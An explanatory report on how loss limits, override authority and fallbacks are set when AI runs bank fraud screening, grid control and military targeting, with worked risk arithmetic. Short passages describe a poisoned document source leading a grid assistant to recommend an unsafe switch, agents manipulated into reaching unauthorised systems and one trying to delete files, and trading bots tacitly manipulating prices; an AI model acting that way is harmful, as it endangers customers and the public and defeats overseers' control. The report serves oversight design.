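# Acceptable loss and human override when AI runs finance, defence and infrastructure

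## What has to be decided before an AI system runs a critical service

Banks, electricity grids and armed forces relied on automation long before today's artificial intelligence (AI). A bank's computers can decline a card payment while the customer is still at the till. Relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and some warships carry guns that can fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an order. This older automation follows rules that engineers wrote. AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and organisations now use them to sort information, recommend actions and, in some places, take those actions.

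The "decision architecture" of a critical service determines who or what makes each decision, within what limits, and who can change or stop it. The off switch, the part that public debate tends to focus on, does little good if nobody knows who may use it or if the service collapses when someone does.

### Three systems and four decisions

A bank runs a model that scores each outgoing payment for signs of fraud and holds the ones that score too high. Some of the held payments are thefts in progress, but others are legitimate, such as a customer's house deposit.

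A transmission operator, the company that runs a country's high-voltage grid, has a control-room system that monitors the flow of power and recommends actions, such as switching a line out of service or asking a power station for more output. An engineer accepts or ignores each recommendation.

A military headquarters has software that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, and proposes targets. A commander decides whether to strike.

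Someone has to settle four things about each of these systems before it goes live: what it optimises, how much loss it may cause, who may override it, and what runs when it is off. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, puts a similar list to banks, covering the limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene. Typical answers for the three systems look like this:

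| | Payment blocker | Grid adviser | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Fraud stopped, weighed against honest payments delayed | Cost of running the grid | Number and military value of targets found, and speed |
| What loss it may cause | Stolen money, customers unable to pay | Damaged equipment, households without power | Civilian deaths, strikes on friendly forces |
| Who may override it | Fraud analyst or duty manager | Engineer on shift | Commander responsible for the strike |
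| What runs when it is off | Fixed rules and manual review | Engineers with written procedures and older software | Analysts who go through the images themselves |

The objective and the loss limit are separate decisions. A system with only an objective will accept any amount of one harm if it gains enough elsewhere. The loss limit caps the harm at an amount of money, lost service or deaths that someone has decided the system may cause or risk. If nobody decides, the system still has a limit of sorts. A fraud model, for example, needs a score above which it holds a payment. The score the engineers pick largely determines how much fraud gets through and how many honest customers have their payments held, whether or not a director ever saw the figure.

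A cruder way to cap the loss is to restrict what the system can reach. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this "bounded deployment". The operator gives the AI narrow permissions, isolates it from other systems, keeps a way to roll back its actions, and requires human approval at set points. These measures don't require estimating how often the model errs, which helps where failures are rare and good statistics on them are lacking.

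A human or an independent device overrides an automated system by stopping, reversing or replacing what it does. Override authority is the recognised right to order an override without asking anyone else first. An engineer who can reach the button but must phone a director before pressing it does not have override authority.

An AI system's fallback, the simpler system or manual procedure that takes over if it fails, can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System, US military software that analyses battlefield data and helps staff find targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. One system is easier to run than ten while it works, but somebody should be able to say whether staff could return to the older tools if it failed.

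### Who acts, and who can stop the action

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. If that person is overloaded or on the phone, the first system does nothing and the second carries on.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add two more arrangements. A system with the human out of the loop runs without routine intervention, within safety constraints its designers set beforehand. With a human in command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the AI works only within them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* matches the arrangements to jobs on a grid or similar network. The AI alone balances load within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. Predictive maintenance and steady operation can have a human on the loop.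 Restoring service after a failure needs a human in the loop, since a mistake can do major harm, and a large crisis needs humans in command.

The scheme is sensible, but it rests on law, technical standards and crisis research, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not test it in a control room. It also leaves a hard problem unsolved, because a spreading blackout calls for judgement about whom to cut off, yet parts of it unfold in milliseconds. An operator will therefore often need several arrangements at once, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge, and someone to decide in advance which arrangement governs each action.

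A soft limit is a warning that the user can dismiss, such as a prompt to confirm an unusually large trade, so it relies on the user's attention at that moment. A hard limit makes the software refuse the order, and the user cannot override it. It relies on the foresight of whoever set it, and it will also block the rare order that was large for a good reason. Designers can also set limits on the AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the measures include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

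These decisions matter more for the newest kind of system, the AI agent, which carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) adds that such systems use tools, learn from feedback and adapt to changing surroundings. If an AI adviser suggests a bad switching action, an engineer can refuse it, but an agent may have taken that action and five further steps based on it before anybody looks.

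### Safe when stopped, dangerous when stopped

Springs press a lift's brake shut and an electric current holds it open. If the current is cut, the car stops where it is. The passengers are stuck, but they do not fall. Engineers call such a machine fail-safe, and an emergency stop button provides nearly all the human override it needs.

Services such as power grids and payment systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that some version of them must keep running while engineers deal with a fault. On a power grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second to hold the frequency of the current steady, at 50 hertz in Europe. If the balancing stops, the frequency drifts, and once it has drifted far enough, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage. This widens the gap between supply and demand, and more generators disconnect. A payment system fails more slowly, but wages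 do not arrive, and firms waiting to be paid cannot pay others.

Operators can stop an AI system without stopping the service only if they have a fallback. If a bank switches off its fraud model, it can let every payment through, and thieves will profit until the model returns. It can hold every payment, which shuts the service down. Or it can apply a few fixed rules, such as blocking large transfers to new recipients, and temporarily accept more missed fraud and more blocked legitimate payments. Each option causes losses, so the loss limit has to cover the time when the AI is off as well as when it is on.

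The danger of switching off an AI targeting system depends on how it is used. In a planned attack, switching it off mostly means that a strike is delayed or does not happen, which spares civilians from the system's mistakes. But when a unit relies on similar software to detect incoming missiles, even a pause can kill people, as it can when AI runs a power grid.

### How much AI the three sectors use in 2026

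Finance has the best numbers. The UK's central bank and its Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey on the subject in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which one firm can appear on several lines:

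| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of the surveyed firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. It also notes that the survey's sample is small and the firms' answers are self-reported.

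These figures probably understate how much AI already acts alone. A fraud-scoring model holds payments without anyone's approval, but few banks would call it an agent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of financial firms were piloting or using AI to detect fraud. In the same survey, 52% of firms were adopting agentic AI, more than half of them only as a pilot, compared with the 80% of British respondents who had deployed agents. The samples differ, and the surveys may also define "agent" differently. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about adoption claims for that reason.

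On power grids, AI still mainly advises rather than controls. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, an analyst firm's briefing on grid operations, describes fast adoption in forecasting and planning but limited use in real-time autonomous control. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reports that the state's grid operator is starting its pilot with outage management.

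Swissgrid, Switzerland's national transmission operator, has gone further. It has to activate "control energy", reserve power that covers the difference between planned and actual supply and demand. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner says that its AI tool began as decision support that operators hardly used, partly because consulting it took too much time. They had been activating control energy for decades and doubted that a machine would do it better. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. It now predicts the need, picks the most economical offers and activates them without approval, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. That is close to a human on the loop, though checking results afterwards is weaker than being able to interrupt. Steiner writes for Swissgrid's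 own blog, so his account of the tool's success is the company's view of itself. By that account, asking busy operators to approve each step was part of what kept the tool from being useful, and Swissgrid responded by removing the approval requirement.

For defence, the available figure is a count of users. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Far fewer than that choose targets, because Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In its targeting role, the software advises and people decide. The advice is getting faster, however. An agent-based tool is meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). If options arrive that quickly,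 the commander's thinking becomes the slow part, much as the Swiss operators' did.

### What changes under stress

An arrangement that works in normal conditions can fail in a crisis, often for several reasons at once. One is that the system receives data unlike its training data. If a rumour spread that a bank was about to collapse, thousands of customers would send large sums within an hour to accounts they had never paid before. A model trained on data from normal weeks would classify these payments as fraud and hold them, as designed. Customers would then tell their friends that they could not get their money out, and the run would speed up. Sharma and Pursiainen write that AI systems may also fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically in conditions that are new to them.

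In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what could happen if autonomous systems spread. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that these systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. People also respond poorly at such moments because stress and too much information narrow their attention.

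Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of this on a power grid. An attacker tampers with a document source that feeds a control-room assistant, which then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An engineer who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks like standard procedure. This strains neighbouring parts of the network, and other tools that draw on the same false information delay the repair. A human is formally in the loop throughout, and no step requires anyone to be careless.

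Many systems reacting at once can also cause trouble. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike when markets are under stress, amplifying the shock. A Wharton School simulation, which 凤凰网 also describes, showed that trading programs could end up manipulating prices just by responding to one another's moves, without communicating. Sharing suppliers also exposes firms to the same failures. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms rate as highly material, according to DIGIT, so one faulty update could reach many firms at once.

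It is hard to say how likely any of this is. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, so most of the evidence comes from simulation and argument. The Bank is now studying the question with the Bank for International Settlements by running simulated markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The committee also said that the damage could arise even where every individual system works as intended. This matters for loss limits because each bank's system can stay within its own cap while the systems together cause losses that no limit covers.

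## How a loss limit becomes a number the system obeys

A board can decide that its fraud system must not block "too many" honest customers, but software needs a quantity it can calculate. Engineers usually supply one by assigning harm a numerical penalty, capping the amount allowed, or setting the probability of harm that triggers an alarm. The three methods are mathematically related.

### A price on harm

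An optimiser is a program that searches for the option with the lowest score. The simplest way to make it take account of harm is to add harm to the score:

score = cost + λ × harm

The penalty weight, λ (lambda), sets how much money the system will spend to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose a grid operator's software measures cost in pounds and harm in megawatt-hours of electricity that customers wanted and did not get. If λ is 5,000, the software will spend up to £5,000 to prevent each megawatt-hour of shortfall, and it will leave customers without power when preventing the shortfall would cost more.

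Putting a price on disconnections doesn't limit their total. On a freezing evening when each extra megawatt-hour costs £6,000 to supply, the same software will keep disconnecting customers for as long as that saves money. For this reason, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to using fixed weights for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. A weight sets a trade-off rather than a level, so engineers learn what level it produces only after they have trained the model. In one of their examples, the search for a weight that would shrink a neural network to half its size took seven full training runs. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, similarly warns that training with a fixed penalty can go on favouring behaviour that earns a high reward while breaking the safety budget.

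### A cap on harm

The alternative is to state how much harm is acceptable. The optimiser then picks the cheapest option that stays within that limit. It will usually use the whole allowance, because reducing harm further costs money and doesn't improve its score, so a loss the board thought of as a worst case can become the planned loss.

Nobody knows the harm in advance, so the cap normally has to refer to probabilities. A "chance constraint" has the form

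P(loss > ℓ) ≤ α

which means that the loss may exceed the level ℓ with probability at most α. A bank might require, for example, that fraud losses exceed £50,000 on no more than 2.5% of days.

Value at risk reverses the same statement. The bank fixes the 2.5% and finds the smallest amount that losses exceed no more often than that. If its 97.5% value at risk is £50,000, losses stay at or below £50,000 on at least 97.5% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes value at risk as the minimum loss in the worst cases and expected shortfall as the expected loss in them.

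The difference matters a great deal for an optimiser. Take two invented policies for releasing payments:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What can happen each day | 10% chance of losing £100,000 | 1% chance of losing £1 million |
| Expected loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 97.5% value at risk | £100,000 | £0 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | £100,000 | £400,000 |

A system that minimises expected loss would rank the two policies equally. Policy B has a value at risk of zero because it loses nothing on 99% of days. Its average loss over the worst 2.5% of days is £400,000, because it loses £1 million on 1% of all days and nothing on the other 1.5%. Under the £50,000 chance constraint, the optimiser must reject A and may choose B. It could still choose B if the rare loss were £1 billion, because the constraint limits how often losses exceed £50,000, not their size.

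The value at risk of a combination of systems can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose two independent systems each have a 2% chance of losing £1 million in a day. Each has a 97.5% value at risk of zero, so their managers can both report no risk. But the chance that at least one system fails is just under 4%, so the pair has a value at risk of £1 million. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori show in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that the expected shortfall of a combination is never more than the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls.

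Bank regulators adopted this view after the 2007–08 financial crisis. Weak rules had left banks with far too little capital against their trading positions, according to FSI's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements' training institute. The Basel Committee (2016), which writes global standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall to capture "tail risk", the risk of rare, very large losses.

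A cap on expected shortfall can stand in for a chance constraint. Expected shortfall is never smaller than value at risk, so a policy that keeps it below £50,000 also keeps value at risk below £50,000. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) therefore classes the cap as a "safe approximation". The cap also rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow, including Policy B, which it is meant to exclude.

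### Every cap implies a price

Suppose the grid operator caps unserved energy at 100 megawatt-hours a year. An engineer reruns the software with a cap of 101, and the yearly running cost falls by £6,000. That saving is the cap's shadow price, the amount gained by relaxing a limit by one unit. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on AI systems that search for information under a budget, interprets its limits on time and text in the same way.

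Whoever keeps the cap at 100 megawatt-hours is spending £6,000 to spare customers the next megawatt-hour of lost supply, even if they would refuse to put a price on a blackout. If the engineer instead removes the cap and enters a penalty weight of £6,000 per megawatt-hour, the software will normally allow a loss of about 100 megawatt-hours. Power regulators often start from a price of this kind, called the value of lost load.

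Shadow prices can be used to check whether caps are consistent. If the company's caps imply £6,000 per megawatt-hour in one region and £60,000 in another, the company could tighten the first cap, relax the second, and have fewer blackouts for the same money. It may have a good reason not to, such as a hospital in the second region, but someone should be able to explain that reason.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalence to score language models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model ought to decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. A wrong answer carries a larger penalty when the consequences would be worse. A needless refusal is also penalised because it sends the user elsewhere for help, and Lei and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on such refusals amounts to a fixed penalty for each one. They set that penalty at 2, against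 a gain of 1 for a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini scored higher overall (0.82 against 0.73), largely because it avoided more of the heavily penalised errors and declined more of the questions it should have. The scores depend on the refusal penalty of 2 and on error penalties that other language models assigned, and a user with different stakes could reasonably choose different numbers.

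Prices and caps are not always interchangeable. Suppose the grid operator has only three plans for a difficult week:

| Plan | Running cost | Expected unserved energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | £200,000 | 0 MWh |
| Middle | £160,000 | 5 MWh |
| Cheap | £100,000 | 10 MWh |

With a cap of 5 megawatt-hours, the software picks the middle plan, but no price would make it do so. Below £10,000 per megawatt-hour the cheap plan has the lowest score, and above £10,000 the cautious plan does. At exactly £10,000 the cheap and cautious plans tie at £200,000, while the middle plan scores £210,000. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a suitable price exists when the problem is convex, which here means roughly that each further unit of safety costs at least as much as the one before. When the problem is not convex, there may be no such price, and training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

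Engineers can get round much of this by letting the price move during training. After each step the program compares the harm with the limit and adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − limit)

The weight rises while the system exceeds its limit and falls when the system is under it, but never goes below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training systems by reward, describes adjusting the weight this way as often the most practical way to train a system under a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues found that, with enough damping on the adjustments, the method reached the right answer on a problem that no fixed weight could solve. They also concede that a model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data, so the operator still has to measure the harm after launch.

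### The alarm threshold

Engineers can calculate the cut-off for a fraud model, or for any other system that estimates the probability of harm, from the costs of its two possible errors. Let c1 be the cost of a false alarm and c2 the cost of a miss. If the probability of harm is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, since the alarm is wasted whenever there is no harm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c2. Acting is the cheaper choice when

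p ≥ c1 / (c1 + c2)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule in this form, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to cybersecurity alerts.

Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a bank £20 in staff time and goodwill, and a missed fraud costs £980. The threshold for blocking a payment is then a fraud probability of 20 / (20 + 980), or 2%, so the bank should block even a payment that is 98% likely to be honest. Out of 50 payments that each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent, about 49 are honest. Blocking those costs 49 × £20 = £980, the same as missing the one fraud.

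A 50% threshold is correct only if holding a legitimate payment costs as much as releasing a fraudulent one. An engineer who leaves it in place treats a delayed payment as being as bad as a £980 theft. The system will then release a payment with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, at an expected cost of £294, rather than hold it at an expected cost of £14.

The 50% figure is a common default. The popular free machine-learning library scikit-learn uses it to turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, but its own documentation page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns that such "hard-coded" rules are "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". A companion page, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, uses German credit records in an example where accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Moving the threshold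 away from 50% cut the total cost on test data from 232 units to 134.

The formula would put that threshold at one in six, about 17%, but the software's search returned 2%. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are right, meaning that about 10% of payments or loans scored at 10% turn out bad. With only 1,000 records, the probabilities were probably off, or the search was fitting noise. Either way, the scores need checking against actual outcomes before anyone uses the formula's threshold in production.

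The check has to be repeated when the model changes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines what happens when developers train a model further on comparisons between pairs of outputs but keep the threshold they chose for the earlier version. As the title indicates, this training can distort probabilities that were accurate. An average accuracy score may not reveal the damage, because a small error near the threshold changes what the system does, while a much larger one far from it may change nothing.

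The right threshold also falls as the possible loss grows. If a false alarm still costs £20, the threshold is 10% for a possible loss of £180 and 0.2% for one of £9,980. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) calculates thresholds for software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 38% to 22%. The paper's version of the formula also includes the cost of correct decisions. A bank may need to include this too, because an analyst spends time on real frauds as well as false alarms.

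A conventional target for false alarms can be as arbitrary as the 50% default. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems to be failing. The researchers tuned one monitor to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new tasks was 7.25%. Although the monitor caught 88% of the failures, its interruptions caused more loss than they prevented. Given the loss from each interruption, the monitor would have had a net benefit only at a false-alarm rate of about 1% or below.

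AI agents built on language models add a further difficulty, because their operators may give them the costs in words and leave the arithmetic to the model. Yamin and colleagues tested six small models on 200 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. Each model gave a probability and then chose whether to act. When asked for a direct answer, the models contradicted their own stated probability in between a quarter and a half of decisions. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half the problems, so that no threshold existed. The models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing only 11% to 43% of the time. Extra training raised this to between 85% and nearly 100%. The models were small enough to run on a company's own hardware, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the largest models are fairly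 coherent. Even so, a bank that knows its costs can compare the probability with the threshold in a line of ordinary code instead of relying on the model.

### Small errors, many decisions

A limit on each decision does not cap the total loss. Suppose a payment system may make at most one error in 100,000 decisions. If it makes ten million decisions a day, it is allowed 100 errors. If each error is a missed fraud costing £980, the bank can lose £98,000 a day without breaching its limit. Doubling the traffic doubles the loss the limit allows. The same arithmetic applies to a limit on expected civilian deaths per strike if software lets a headquarters carry out more strikes.

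An operator who wants to limit total errors can work backwards to an error rate per decision. To average one error a day, the system needs a rate of one in ten million. To keep the chance of any error during the day below 1%, the operator can divide that 1% by the day's ten million decisions, which gives a rate of one in a billion. This division, called the Bonferroni method, is safe even if the errors are related, though *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) treats it as conservative. Few operators could show from test data that a model errs only once in a billion decisions.

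An average also doesn't show how errors cluster. An average of a hundred errors a day could mean about a hundred every day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the next, after a faulty update. A fraud team can handle a hundred a day, but 10,000 at once could overwhelm the staff who answer the phones and use up the cash set aside for refunds.

A bank can cap the total loss directly by keeping a running total. Frauds often come to light weeks later, so the bank can't wait for confirmed losses. It can instead add the expected loss on each payment (the probability of fraud times the amount) when it releases the payment, and tighten the threshold as the running total approaches the day's budget. The accuracy of the running total depends on the accuracy of the fraud probabilities.

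A cap on the total has the opposite weakness. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual method of training under a safety budget limits the total cost over a run but guarantees nothing about any particular moment. A system could stay within an annual budget by behaving perfectly for months and then taking one very dangerous action, or by concentrating all its errors on one group of customers. Critical services therefore need both kinds of limit.

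### Where the numbers fail

Tails are hard to estimate because they contain few events. A loss that strikes on one day in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 days of records. Expected shortfall can't correct for this, because it averages only the bad days in the data. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calibrate their expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months for their portfolio, in a history going back at least to 2007. This stops them from relying on a few quiet years. It doesn't supply data on events with no precedent, such as a market in which thousands of AI agents react to one another, and a new targeting system may have no comparable history.

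A harm left out of the objective has no effect on the system's decisions. The £20 assigned to a wrongly blocked payment may cover the phone call and the apology, but not the harm to a customer who loses a house because the deposit arrived late. If the average harm is really £200, the threshold should be 17% instead of 2%, and the bank has been blocking far too many payments. Optimisation won't reveal the error, because the system's performance is scored using the same £20 figure.

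Some numbers were never approved by anyone, such as a default of 50% or a penalty weight that an engineer picked because training went smoothly with it. Even careful designers have to enter some value. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a proposed design for companies that use AI agents, Goujon (2026) suggests that security controls should refuse fewer than 0.1% of legitimate actions in high-frequency finance and fewer than 2% in administrative work. Goujon labels these figures as design targets that no one has measured. The amounts above which a human must approve an action are left for later calibration to each bank's risk appetite, the level of risk its board has agreed to take. A hurried team could easily copy the figures without noting that they are unmeasured targets.

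The system will trade harms off at some rate whether or not anyone writes the rate down, and people can inspect and contest a written number. This is a reason to write one down, despite some people's objection that it is wrong to reduce blackouts or deaths to a number at all. Ramirez and colleagues apply this argument to caps. The system either stays within a stated cap or it doesn't, and raising the cap is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of settings.

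That is a good reply, provided somebody with the standing to object sees the number in units they understand. Most directors could argue about whether £20 is a fair price for leaving a customer stranded at a till, but few would query a penalty weight of 0.3 in a configuration file.

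## Who sets the limit in banks and power systems

Limits on acceptable loss start with legislators and regulators and end as a penalty weight in an engineer's configuration file. In a bank, they pass through the board and several layers of managers, each of whom makes them more precise.

### From the law to the fraud threshold

The law mostly determines who pays for mistakes made by a bank's software, and rarely limits how many it may make. Capital rules make banks fund part of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and riskier banks need more of it. Other rules assign particular losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks now bear most of the cost when they miss this kind of fraud, which gives them a reason to hold more payments.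 When they hold a legitimate payment, such as a house deposit, the customer still bears most of the harm.

The board then sets the bank's risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines this as the total level and types of risk a firm is willing to take to meet its objectives, within what it can bear. The definition appears in the FSB's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. British banks also set an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to an important service they will allow.

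Suppose a board decides that the bank can accept fraud losses of £36.5 million a year. The head of payments converts that to £100,000 a day. If each missed fraud costs £980, as in the earlier example, the model is allowed to miss about 102 frauds a day, and an engineer looks for the threshold that would have produced that figure on past payments. The threshold also determines how many honest payments the bank holds, though nobody in this chain has decided what that number should be. A board that wants to control it needs to set a second limit, which can conflict with the first. If no threshold satisfies both, the bank needs a better model or more analysts, or the board has to relax one of the limits.

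Trading works much the same way, with an extra layer. The board decides how much trading loss it will accept, and this becomes a limit for each desk, a group of traders with its own strategy. The limit is often a value at risk, alongside caps on particular positions. Below that, the software that sends orders has a maximum order size and a range of prices it will accept. An engineer can test an order-size cap in a minute by submitting an order that is too big. A value-at-risk limit is much harder to test, because managers compare it with a number produced by a model.

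In January 2012, London traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office were building up large positions in credit derivatives, and the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for several days. The bank then introduced a new model, and the office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions. JPMorgan's inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. The positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

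### Who checks and who answers

Banks try to catch such errors with three lines of defence. First, the business unit that runs a system assesses and controls the system's risks. A separate risk and compliance function then challenges that assessment, and internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. For the fraud model, the payments team would choose the threshold, and the risk function would test it on data the payments team had not used. Auditors would look for evidence that the test took place and that somebody acted on the result.

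The FSB's draft calls it essential that the people who test and audit AI are separate from its developers and have the skill and authority to challenge them. Separation isn't enough by itself, since JPMorgan's model reviewers did not work for the traders and still approved the spreadsheet model.

The UK also holds individual executives responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, banks must name a senior executive responsible for each area of the business and give the regulators a written statement of that person's duties. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can fine or ban the executive, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The executive responsible for payments is therefore also responsible for the payment model, even if the job description doesn't mention AI.

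A 2018 failure at the British bank TSB suggests how this might apply to AI that a bank buys from outside. TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting the main supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them enough. An executive who relies on an AI company's unchecked assurances about how its model behaves is in a similar position.

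However, the rule only punishes careless conduct that leads to a breach, so it doesn't help a customer whose loss is within the bank's limits.

### What the Financial Stability Board asks of boards

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 practices, four on governing the whole organisation and eight on managing individual AI systems from selection to monitoring. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, the law firm Skadden still expects them to influence how supervisors treat banks. A bank that ignored them might have to justify that decision to its supervisors.

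Under the draft's first practice, boards would account for AI when they set the firm's risk appetite. They could prohibit some uses outright, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. In setting these limits, they would consider how independently a system acts, how much it could hurt customers and how far the firm depends on outside suppliers. Under the final version, firms would still align their use of AI with their risk appetite, and senior leaders would oversee this.

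The draft also recommends that, where possible, firms decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see a system's results. This makes it harder to justify a disappointing model afterward. In one of its case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, but the model did not consistently outperform the older, non-AI one. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would handle in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. If a firm can't understand a system well enough to keep the risk within its risk appetite, the FSB suggests considering a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

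The draft lists possible controls for AI agents. A firm could define actions that an agent must never take and others that need a person's approval. It could also require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or deny the agent direct access to payment systems. The final guidance is firmer. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee agents more closely where the risk is higher.

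Triggers for human review need to cover more than the size of a single payment. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay refunds of up to £100 and sends anything larger to a member of staff. An agent trying to clear a backlog could pay a £500 refund in five instalments without triggering a review, so the bank also needs a cap on the total per customer and per day. Some dangerous actions involve no payment, and a trigger based on payment value would miss them. DIGIT describes a test at a large life insurer in which people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

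The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warned instead in the final text that agents don't think as people do and may interpret a goal in a way its author never intended. Managers therefore have to write limits more tightly for agents. A new employee told to "clear the queue of held payments by five o'clock" will understand that this doesn't mean releasing all of them at 4:59, but a manager can't safely assume that an agent will.

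Industry had asked for that change. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), which speaks for large financial firms, broadly supported the June draft but raised several objections:

- Boards should set strategy and risk appetite, and should not approve individual models.
- Not every use of AI needs human oversight. Automated checks may work better for low-risk uses, and regulators should judge oversight by whether it is effective, rather than by whether a review step exists on paper.
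- Firms are best placed to decide which uses of AI are "material", the label that determines how strict the controls are.
- Most banks' language models come from a few suppliers that do not share their training data or testing methods. Banks may also lack the bargaining power to demand more, or be unable to switch.

The first objection is sensible, since a board that reviewed every model at a large bank would have time for little else. The second is also right about review steps that exist only on paper. The third deserves more suspicion. A bank that decides which uses are material also decides which ones get the strictest controls, and it has a financial interest in keeping that list short. Supervisors would at least need to see what the bank left off. The fourth is mostly a worrying statement of fact.

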